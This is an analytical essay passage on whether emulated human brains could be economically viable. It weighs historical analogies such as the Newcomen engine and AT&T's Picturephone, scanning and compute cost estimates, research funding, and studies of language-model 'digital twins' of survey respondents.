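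IBM had designed the 1401, so it could also work from the machine's list of instructions, though the list was incomplete. According to Garner, Brooks had criticised the 1401 for undocumented operations that programmers discovered and came to rely on, and Garner assumes that these caused trouble during the emulation work. A brain has no list of instructions. Someone emulating one would have IBM's commercial reason for copying, since people's skills are expensive to reproduce, but would have to use the 6502 team's method.

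### Would a brain be worth porting?

Tyler argues that emulation is a poor way to port a brain. Programmers port a program by emulation only when most of the complexity is in the program. He thinks a brain's large-scale structure mostly organises itself as small components interact with each other and with the outside world. Most of the complexity is therefore in those components, which the emulator would have to reproduce, and in the environment, which no scan would capture. He also says brains have no clean division between software and hardware, so it isn't clear what an engineer would be moving from one machine to another.

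Hanson thinks a scan and a model of each type of cell would be enough to copy a brain. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons but perhaps only a few thousand types of cell. If a fairly simple model is enough for each type, nearly all the complexity is in how the cells connect, which the scan would record.

Hanson (2016) also thinks rewriting would be very hard. In the mailing-list debate *Critical take on The Age of Em*, he compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the form a computer runs and people can barely read. He argued that an engineer would struggle to extract a clean, general version even with dozens of similar programs to study. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles. As evidence, he pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass large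 parts of the nervous system and move a limb. Hanson answered that one such result doesn't show that the brain is more modular than most software, and that old statistical programs, which also learn from data, would be just as hard to untangle.

The disagreement comes down to how complicated the cells are and whether developers can reproduce a person's skills by training software.

| | Simple cell models are enough | Cell models must be complicated |
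|---|---|---|
| Training can't reproduce the skills | Copying is cheaper, as Hanson expects | Both routes are slow and expensive |
| Training can reproduce the skills | Either route could win | Engineered AI is cheaper, as Tyler expects |

The evidence so far favours Tyler on both questions. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but no one has completely emulated it, which suggests that the copier is not simple. Part of the problem may be missing data, because the diagram does not give the strength of each connection. Developers have trained software to do a lot of skilled work without deciphering the brain's code. Smigrodzki may have been wrong about the brain's modules, but a few learning principles and a lot of data have achieved more than Hanson's comparison with old financial software would suggest.

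The comparison with IBM also overstates what copying would save. IBM's customers each had their own payroll and stock programs, so rewriting them meant doing the work thousands of times, but an AI developer can train one accounting system and sell it to every firm. In the earlier example, if one new $5 million package could replace the programs at all 1,000 firms, the $11 million emulator wouldn't be worth its cost. The cost of training every accountant in the world likewise doesn't matter to an investor if one piece of software can replace them all.

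### An engine that wasted nearly all its coal

Savery's steam engine failed in mines, although people who think a faulty em could sell might cite the steam engine as a precedent. Grace's Guide, a history of British industry, says it could raise water about 96 feet, while mines were 150 to 300 feet deep. A mine would have needed several engines stacked in the shaft, each of which burned a lot of fuel and might explode.

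The ironmonger Thomas Newcomen had a working alternative by 1712. His engine filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense it, and air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston pulled down one end of a large beam, and the other end lifted the pump rods. According to *The Newcomen Engine*, the 1712 machine could lift 10 gallons of water 153 feet at each stroke, 12 times a minute. That is about five and a half horsepower. By Savery's reckoning, a mine would have needed to keep about 30 horses to do the same work day and night.

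Newcomen's steam engine was crude. Rolt and Allen (1977), in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen*, explain that he thought a boiler's steam output was proportional to the amount of water in it, but it depends on the area the fire heats. His early boilers were so weak that he added a float to make the engine wait after each stroke until there was enough steam for the next. An engine at Austhorpe, near Leeds, is said to have burned out four boilers in four years.

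It also wasted most of its fuel. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton measured 15 engines around Newcastle. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* reports that they raised an average of 5.59 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal. If a bushel weighed 84 pounds, the average engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, and turned less than 1% of the coal's energy into useful work.

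Coal mines bought the engines anyway because they had cheap coal and a lot of water to remove. At Smeaton's rate, the 1712 engine would have burned about 1.8 tons of coal a day. If a horse cost one shilling a day to keep, 30 horses would have cost 30 shillings. With coal at 3 shillings a ton beside the mine, the engine's fuel would have cost about 5 shillings a day. With coal at 20 shillings a ton in a distant county, it would have cost 36 shillings, more than the horses. Ignoring the price of the engine, the break-even coal price was about 17 shillings a ton. The patent's owners could charge up to £350 a year, or about 19 shillings a day, which would lower the break-even price to about 6 shillings a ton.

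Cornwall's copper and tin mines offer something close to a test of this explanation. They badly needed drainage, but coal had to come by sea and the government taxed it. After Parliament agreed to refund the tax on coal for the mines' engines, mine owners installed them "in great numbers" and reopened mines they had abandoned, according to the treatise on Cornish engines. This happened without a sudden large improvement in the engines, because the refund made their main fault, heavy coal use, less expensive.

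Sales also did not quickly make the engines better. In *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, Kitsikopoulos (2017) compared 111 measurements of fuel use with what experts of the time thought each engine should burn. He found no consistent improvement in how well engineers ran the Newcomen engine for the first 25 years after it appeared. Consistent progress came only afterwards, and James Watt's later engine followed the same pattern. A company that hopes to pay for a good em by selling bad ones should allow for a similar delay, which would also give general AI more time to arrive.

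Buyers considered more than price. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* finds that water power remained cheaper than steam throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but steam engines could run far from a river, wherever their owners could get coal. Buyers might similarly pay more than a human wage for an em that could work at times, at speeds or in places that no suitable person could. Even so, new machines were "only rarely" immediately and obviously profitable, according to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, whom O'Sullivan (2021) quotes in *Power & Profit*.

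The Newcomen engine is more like an expensive em than a faulty one. It used far too much coal, but it did pump the water out of mines. An em that gives sound legal advice for $50 an hour in running costs would likewise be useful but expensive. If an em costs $5 an hour but sometimes invents a contract clause, its customers can't tell which advice is sound without paying someone to check.

### A telephone with pictures

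AT&T launched its Picturephone service, which combined a telephone with a small black-and-white television, in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970. Digital Trends reports that AT&T spent an estimated $500 million on it. Company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. After a year, Pittsburgh had 33 sets.

The Picturephone did what AT&T said it would, but customers already had telephones. Noll argues in *Anatomy of a failure* that technology and cost had little to do with its failure. The picture added little to an ordinary call, and for some people it may have made the call worse. According to Big Think, newspaper stories about an earlier version raised concerns that people would have to keep their houses tidy and be dressed and shaved whenever the phone rang.

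Noll may be too quick to dismiss cost as a reason the Picturephone failed. People wanted to see each other, but not enough to pay what it cost then. Each set needed three pairs of wires and an amplifier every mile, and there was no long-distance service. The first customers also had hardly anyone to call. Years later, once people owned phones and laptops with cameras and could add video for almost nothing, they used it constantly. *Illusion of Failure* argues that the Picturephone helped prepare the way for later video calling, and quotes the historian Kenneth Lipartito's remark that others carry on when a bold project fails. But that later benefit would have given investors in 1970 little reason to fund it.

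Unlike a Picturephone, which is useless until other people have one, an emulated engineer can be useful even if it is the only em. But AT&T's forecast is a reason to be cautious about Hanson's argument from the size of the wage bill, because AT&T had an enormous existing market of telephone users and almost none of them wanted the new product at its price.

### What a faulty em would have to beat

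Newcomen's customers compared his engine with horses, and AT&T's compared the Picturephone with a telephone. Neither group cared how the product compared with a perfect one. A faulty em would therefore need at least one job in which it already beat whatever the employer was using, after paying for supervision and mistakes:

running cost of the em + cost of its errors < full cost of the best alternative

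With $30 of checking for each hour of work, the $20 emulated accountant costs $50, still $10 less than the $60 human. But suppose engineered software does the same work for $1 but makes more mistakes and needs $40 of checking. At $41, it is the cheapest option despite being less reliable. Buyers who tolerate errors don't necessarily favor the em, because they may also tolerate errors from a cheaper rival, as many customers of language models do.

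The em's equivalent of a coal mine would be a job where its faults do little harm, human help is scarce and other software is no use. One example would be a dam with a 40-year-old control system that only one retired engineer understands. A copy of her mind that forgets every conversation after ten minutes could still explain what a particular alarm means. The owner might pay several hundred dollars an hour for that, and someone at the dam could test most of the copy's answers. Like IBM's customers, the owner would be paying to keep an old system that nobody wants to rewrite.

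But dams like this would not pay for much brain research. An ironmonger could develop the Newcomen engine, and British mines and other users had bought about a hundred by 1733. If a developer spent $10 billion on emulation, it would need a profit of $100 million from each of its first hundred customers to recover the money. Early sales could fund later research only if the first suitable jobs were common or extraordinarily valuable.

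### Examples that people happen to remember

These cases don't establish how likely emulation is to come first or make money. There are too few of them, and the people who cite them usually know in advance what the cases will show. Tyler, for example, chose submarines and solar panels and left out insulin, and someone defending emulation would mention the 1401 before the 6502.

Even AI Impacts, which had no obvious stake in whether birds or aeroplanes did better, says it chose its cases informally and included some planes "for reasons that are now obscure". Adding one more aircraft reversed one of its two main results. AI Impacts calls the study weak evidence, partly because neither the animals nor most of the machines were optimised purely to save energy. All the cases in its index for the comparison concern flight.

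Memory makes the selection worse, because people remember a crude first version like the Newcomen engine when better ones followed it, and few remember one that led nowhere. Ptak's article that mentions Savery's promise about horses is about dog engines, another way of harnessing animals, which Ptak calls useless. Such failures rarely appear in arguments about what usually happens to new technology. Rolt and Allen warn of a related "error of hindsight", in which solutions that took Newcomen years to find look obvious to people who already know them. The same error could make the Picturephone's failure seem more predictable than it was to the company that spent half a billion dollars on it.

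A fairer test would start with a list that neither side had chosen, such as every natural ability that inventors tried to reproduce in one decade's patents. Researchers could then record whether the first product sold in each case was a copy, a substitute or the original animal. The results might still be a poor guide to brains, because a simulated brain, unlike any earlier copy, could help to design its own replacement.

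## What it would cost, and what has been spent

Rough cost estimates now exist for brain emulation. A developer would pay once to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model, and could spread that cost over many copies. Somebody would also have to pay for computers every hour that a copy runs, and this hourly cost determines whether an employer would want to use one at all.

Most of the figures here come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, who led their project. They want more people to work on emulation, and one of them holds shares in Eon Systems, an emulation company. Their figures for existing equipment, such as the speed of a microscope, are fairly reliable. Their budgets for brains that nobody has scanned are guesses, and Schons says his own could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

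### Scanning a mouse, then a person

The best-known estimate is for a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Schons summarises a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which put the cost of imaging the whole brain at $200–300 million. The imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years. Having people check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole job could take 17 years.

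Checking costs so much because the software makes mistakes as it follows a nerve fibre from slice to slice, either breaking one neuron into several pieces or joining two together. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a person needs about 40 hours to correct the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse's cortex, which comes to $400 at $10 an hour. Most mouse neurons are smaller and easier to correct, and the Wellcome range works out at $100–300 each. Zanichelli and colleagues give a looser figure for the whole brain, "upwards of $1 billion". On either figure, checking the tracing costs several times as much as taking the pictures.

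That may already be out of date. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that suggests several ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then uses a network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to reject shapes a real neuron would be unlikely to have. Google reports that a proofreader using it can get through 84 times as much tissue. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the cost of proofreading would fall from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million, about the same as the imaging. But Google measured the gain on high-quality images, and nobody has shown that it holds for other kinds of data.

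Imaging is getting cheaper too. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, which can enlarge the tissue 16 times or more. Synapses are then visible under an ordinary light microscope. The method can also show where particular proteins are, so an emulation team would get some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. A non-profit laboratory, E11 Bio, gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can recognise the same neuron on both sides of a damaged slice.

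With all three advances, Schons thinks $100 million and five years could be enough to map a mouse brain, though elsewhere in the essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. Even the higher figure is less than a twentieth of the 2023 estimate.

Schons estimates the cost of mapping a human brain by multiplying the mouse estimate by a thousand. The first map would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already be paid for. These figures may be too low, because imaging time depends on volume, and a human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain but only about 1,200 times as many neurons. At the rates Zanichelli and colleagues give, the fastest electron microscopes would need about 190,000 microscope-years to image one human brain, so finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes. Advanced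 electron microscopes cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so the microscopes alone would cost $10–190 billion.

Expansion microscopy might be much cheaper. One team used a fairly inexpensive microscope to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. Another team's microscope costs at most $250,000 and records 56 times as fast, but its images are too coarse for that. If someone could combine the first team's detail with the second team's speed, about 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year for roughly $4 billion. Nobody has done this, and the figure leaves out preparing the tissue, storing the images and tracing the neurons.

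Storing uncompressed images of one human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a sixth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. A recent method could compress them by a factor of 128, to around 20 exabytes, which a large technology company could probably store.

Copying would make even a $100 billion scan affordable. If a million copies each worked 2,000 hours a year for ten years, the scan would add only $5 to the cost of an hour's work. The cost of running the copies is a much bigger obstacle.

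### What an hour of em time would cost

The hourly running cost is

cost per hour of em time = number of chips × hourly rent per chip ÷ speed relative to a human

The number of chips needed depends mostly on memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing the current state of one mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need the same, the 86 billion in a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The H100, a chip used in many AI data centres, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one em would need 16,000 to 32,000 of them. Schons gives a slightly wider memory range, which works out to about 12,500 to 37,500 chips, and he estimates 20,000.

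At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. To compete with a worker who earns $50 an hour, the em's cost would have to fall 800-fold, which is nearly ten halvings. At $1 it would have to fall 400-fold and at $4 it would have to fall 1,600-fold, so halving or doubling the rent changes the total by only one halving. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would cut the number needed by a factor of 3.6, but they would save money only if each rented for less than 3.6 times as much.

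| Version of the em, at $2 per chip-hour | Chips | Cost per hour | Fall needed to reach $50 | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons's estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 | 800-fold | 9.6 |
| Simplest neurons (15 KB each) | 16,000 | $32,000 | 640-fold | 9.3 |
| More detailed neurons (30 KB each) | 32,000 | $64,000 | 1,280-fold | 10.3 |
| Schons's estimate, with memory doubled to allow learning | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,600-fold | 10.6 |
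| Schons's estimate, with nine-tenths of the memory saved | 2,000 | $4,000 | 80-fold | 6.3 |
| Schons's estimate, run all day for eight hours of work | 20,000 | $120,000 | 2,400-fold | 11.2 |
| The 2024 Fudan simulation | 14,000 | $3.4 million | 67,000-fold | 16.0 |

Replacing a realistic neuron model with the simplest common one cuts the arithmetic for each neuron by a factor of 25 or more but only halves the memory, because the computer still has to store the state of each of the neuron's thousands of synapses. The simplest model treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming signals, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. It takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond. A more realistic model, which tracks the channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane, can take over a thousand.

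Large savings would have to come from the synapses. A developer might find that most of a brain's weak synapses make no difference and delete them, as in the fifth row. Nobody has shown that a brain model would still work without them. The Fudan team's model had far fewer synapses than a real brain, but it had no skills or memories, so it can't show whether those would be preserved.

Even the 20,000-chip estimate assumes efficient software. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain takes about ten billion billion operations a second, or 500 trillion for each of the 20,000 chips. An H100 can run that fast on the regular matrix arithmetic used to train AI models, but it reaches only about 130 trillion on less regular work like simulating synapses. At that rate, one em would need about 77,000 chips.

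Programmers can avoid much of this work. A standard simulation updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical neuron in the human cortex fires only a few times a second. In an event-driven simulation, the computer updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could reduce the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude, so that the number of chips needed would again depend on memory. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and few of neuroscientists' programs can work this way yet.

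The Fudan simulation shows how far practice is from these estimates. It ran at 1/120 of human speed, mainly because the chips were waiting for messages from one another. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of simulated time would have cost $3.4 million. Unlike the Fudan simulation, the first em Miller imagined in 2008 could think, and it cost $3 million an hour.

Buying the hardware would be cheaper than renting it. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. One such machine, El Capitan, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for at least one em. Spread over five years, $600 million comes to about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff, which is still 270 times the $50 wage.

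How long ten halvings would take depends on which part of the computer limits the em. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed of reading from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. If chip rents stayed the same, an 800-fold improvement would take about 12 years at the first rate, 28 at the second and 40 at the third. A thousandfold software saving, which Hanson thought would come easily, would be enough on its own, but only if it reduced memory use and messages between chips, not just arithmetic.

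Fast ems are harder still. The chips have 100 microseconds for each round of updates at human speed but only 10 at ten times human speed, and they must also exchange messages in that time. An emulated engineer who finishes a year's design work in five weeks may therefore be impossible on this kind of hardware, even for a customer willing to pay for it.

All these figures could be far too low, because nobody knows how much detail an em needs. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the question is still open. Zanichelli and colleagues' two reference models leave out long-term learning, so both describe an em that forgets each conversation, like the one in an earlier section. The models also leave out the cost of fitting an em to biological data before it can run, because the researchers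 found no reliable way to estimate it.

### Worm, fly, fish and mouse

A lack of biological data, rather than the cost of computing, explains why nobody has emulated a small animal. A fly-sized model fits on a single modern chip.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share of neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from several animals | About half | Crawl in a realistic zigzag and respond to simple cues |
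| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | No whole-brain recording of single cells | Reproduce circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Imaged, with checking under way | About 80% | Reproduce some eye movements and reactions to moving scenes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | About 1% | Reproduce some responses of a small patch of visual cortex |

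Research on the worm shows why a wiring map is not enough to simulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate worm neurons and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with, which a scan of the wiring alone would miss. Recording signals from a crawling worm is also difficult, because its head swings so fast that software loses track of the cells. Schons warns against treating the failure to simulate the worm as proof that larger brains can't be simulated, since small animals can be harder to record from than big ones.

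The Berkeley fly model did surprisingly well with very little data. Its builders knew the wiring but not the strength of individual synapses, so they adjusted a single number that set the strength of them all. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. But its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, unlike those in a living fly, and the test covered only a few well-studied circuits. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its normal resting level.

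The zebrafish project is the closest to what an emulation team needs. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one young fish while it responded to images, then scanned the same fish's brain. This lets them compare the neurons' activity with their wiring. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to complete the wiring map in 2026.

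Researchers have imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons, but by early 2025 they had fully checked only about 1,700 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues think no foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a living mouse brain, because light scatters too much in deep tissue. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse or a person will have to learn from smaller animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry.

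In March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly. The company had connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation research, says Eon's chief executive then seemingly confirmed on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts got millions of views.

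Within days Eon Systems was more modest. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the virtual fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and credited the public wiring map and earlier brain models that the team had built on. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, critics asked for evidence that the model showed the activity pattern a real fly uses to keep track of its heading. They also asked how the brain could control the legs when the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord.

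Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, gave the most telling answer. *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, describes how her team connected a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination until it moved the body successfully. If a worm's wiring can drive a fly's body after enough training, lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has reproduced a fly's mind. The video of Eon's fly would therefore not have helped an investor tell a good project from a bad one.

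### Who has paid so far

Governments have paid for the largest projects. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue. The project ran until 2024, and the Swiss government provided most of the money, about 20 million francs a year in the later stages. Its largest recent model covered 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

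Blue Brain's researchers placed model neurons at the densities they had measured in real rat tissue, joined them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the totals matched. The model didn't copy the wiring of any particular rat. Its activity resembled recordings from living animals in several tests, but the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that a model built this way is realistic only statistically, and different settings can also produce similar activity. This method could help researchers understand how cortex works, but it couldn't reproduce what one animal had learned, much less the training of a human accountant.

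Markram also led the much larger Human Brain Project at its start. The European Union chose it as a flagship research programme in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years, and Markram spoke of simulating a whole human brain in that time. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management. The project then changed its leadership and shifted towards brain atlases, computing tools and shared data. When it ended in 2023, it had received about €600 million, roughly half the planned budget, and had produced useful research tools but no simulated human brain.

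The US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme in 2023 to develop ways of mapping connections across whole brains. It includes a $33 million Harvard-led project to map part of the mouse hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues say that changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have disrupted the funding, though the technical work continued. Public money may therefore not be a reliable way to fund emulation until companies take over.

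Private funding specifically for emulation is much smaller. On his project page, Schons lists Fieldcrest Ventures, the Foresight Institute and his own company as the funders of the 2025 report. E11 Bio relies on non-profit backing, while Eon is a company. Schons thinks $100 million would pay for emulating a fly or a young fish. Flourish, which is looking for the brain's core algorithm, reportedly has far more than that, but it wants to build AI.

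Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 work on it or in closely related fields. At $200,000 a year each for salary and equipment, 500 people would cost $100 million a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, roughly 7,250 times as much, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported that year.

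This comparison exaggerates the difference in enthusiasm. The four firms are mostly buying buildings and computers for products that already have customers, and some of the money supports ordinary cloud services. Emulation has no product, so a fairer comparison would be with spending on AI research before anyone could sell much of it. Still, if the firms spent all $725 billion on chips at an illustrative $30,000 each, they could run only about 1,200 ems, far too few for a mass workforce.

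### No demand, or not yet?

A sceptic can cite this record as evidence that nobody wants emulated people. Hanson's supporters can answer that investors are waiting for the cost to fall, as his scenario predicts.

The second explanation is easy to accept for the period when Hanson first wrote about this. If processing speed for a given price has tripled every two years, an em that costs $40,000 an hour in 2026 would have cost about $800 million an hour in 2008. Even at the slower rate for memory speed, it would have cost nearly $3 million an hour. Nobody in 2008 had a usable method of scanning a human brain either. An investor who was certain that employers would want a $20-an-hour accountant would still have had no reason to fund one.

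Investors' reluctance to fund the cheap first steps is harder to explain. Schons estimates that about $100 million would pay for the first good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons and for experiments to find out which biological details matter. That is a modest sum if emulation would eventually be worth trillions, but investors may doubt that it would be. They may also prefer to let someone else pay for results that every later project could use. In 2026 they can instead put the same $100 million into AI, which already has customers.

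Low spending fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence of what a cheap, working em would be worth to an employer. It is stronger evidence about whether markets would speed up the research. Scanning became much cheaper between 2023 and 2026, mainly because of AI software, expansion microscopy and non-profit work, none of which depended on anyone expecting to rent out ems.

The next large expense, the first convincing mouse emulation, will be a better test. Schons estimates that it will cost about $1 billion, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it would probably trigger massive investment in human emulation. Hanson expected dozens of teams to start competing once $1 billion could buy a 1% chance at a human worker, but even a successful mouse project would have nothing to rent out. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions more, which is less than the $100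 billion he estimates for mapping a human brain. An investor who funded the mouse would therefore also be betting that scanning will become much cheaper before anyone emulates a human.

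## Imitations of people built from language models

Investors have been slow to pay $100 million for the emulation of a fly, but they have paid more than that for a cheaper kind of simulated person. In July 2026 Simile, a year-old company in Palo Alto, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, as Dina reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). Simile sells "agentic twins", programs that answer questions as particular consumers would. These are behavioural imitations, which copy what people say and do but not their brains. Nobody can buy an em yet, so sales of imitations are the closest we have to a market test of the conditional claim.

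### From a transcript to an imitation

The best-known study is "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People", which a Stanford-led team released in 2024. The current version, "AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion" (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), repeats the study with a much newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The team had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked fixed questions, such as a request for the person's life story, and made up follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also filled in surveys, took part in experiments and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

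To imitate a participant, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing the transcript, an instruction to answer as that person, and up to four survey questions. They left out any answers they wanted the model to predict. This method doesn't change the model itself, so it can't imitate the person without the transcript. Other developers put a person's survey answers or writings in the prompt instead, or train the model further on them.

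Park compared the result to a good friend or a therapist predicting how someone would answer. "The language model is trying to role-play as the person it just interviewed," he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A friend who can predict an accountant's opinions may still be unable to do her job.

### What 85% accuracy means

The original headline was that the imitations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with 85% accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* explains what the figure is a percentage of:

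normalised accuracy = share of answers the imitation matches ÷ share the person matches two weeks later

This correction is sensible, because an imitation can't be expected to predict answers that people themselves change. But it makes weak predictions look strong. In the current version, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, and always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3%. That gives a normalised accuracy of 75% without any information about the individual participants.

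| What the prediction uses | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Progress from the common answer to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

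The last column is the fairest guide to how much of the individual an imitation captures. Two-thirds is impressive for a few hours of questions, but it doesn't require anything like a mind. Decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, matched 72.6% of the answers after training on other participants' responses. The imitations also needed surprisingly little detail. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

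The imitations did much worse at predicting people's choices in five games involving money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitations with the most information had an average error of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so two hours of each person's life story and a long questionnaire had added nothing. When participants played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.21. Park and colleagues found that the model's choices were closer than people's to those that earn the most money.

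Three members of the team co-founded Simile and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the later revisions after it was founded.

### Old questions and new ones

Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University got less encouraging results. They built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), from 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Imitations made from those answers at first looked about as good as Park's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the imitations reached 71.7% accuracy on questions the researchers had held back, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency.

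For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or how they felt about algorithms in hiring. They scored each imitation by how close its answer was to the person's, so an answer of 6 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The imitations averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 when given no information about the person and 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts. Random answers scored 0.629.

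The detailed answers helped more with telling people apart. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Imitations based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while imitations based on the detailed answers might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are one point off each time, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. Even so, the average correlation between the imitations and the people was only 0.20, so the imitations accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

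Newer models may explain part of the gap between the two groups' results, but the Columbia group also tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and did no better. Differences in the questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In its new studies, the Columbia group asked about things that the earlier questionnaires often had not covered. Work is more like the Columbia test, because an employer mostly needs a worker to handle problems that nobody has already asked her about.

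To build Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama on more than ten million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur can predict a participant's next choice from what has happened so far in the experiment, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* says that it improved predictions for new people and new experiments. But it mainly learned how people in general behave in experiments. When Peng and colleagues used it as the base for their imitations, it did worse than GPT-4.1, though they say its older underlying model or their own formatting could explain this.

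Work from 2026 mostly warns about how to read such scores. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. Many models had a low average error because they guessed near the population average, which reveals little about the individual. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that matching someone's questionnaire answers is a narrow kind of likeness, and that Park's team did not test whether the imitations could fool people who know the person well or maintain the likeness over months.

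### Right about a crowd, wrong about its members

A company testing an advertisement doesn't need to know what any one customer thinks. If half of a town supports a new road and an imitation of each resident answers by tossing a coin, the simulated poll will be almost exactly right even though about half of the individual answers are wrong. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) also warns that matching a group's results does not show that an imitation preserves individual answers.

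Errors cancel like this only if they are independent, and imitations that run on the same model share its errors. Peng and colleagues found that the average answer of their imitations differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. They estimate that this makes the average about as inaccurate as a poll of ten people, no matter how many imitations a company runs.

The largest independent test was Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate the respondents to three of Pew's own surveys and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Over nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were off by an average of 12 percentage points. Simulated approval of President Trump's performance was 46%, compared with a real figure of 34%, even though polling on that question goes back years.

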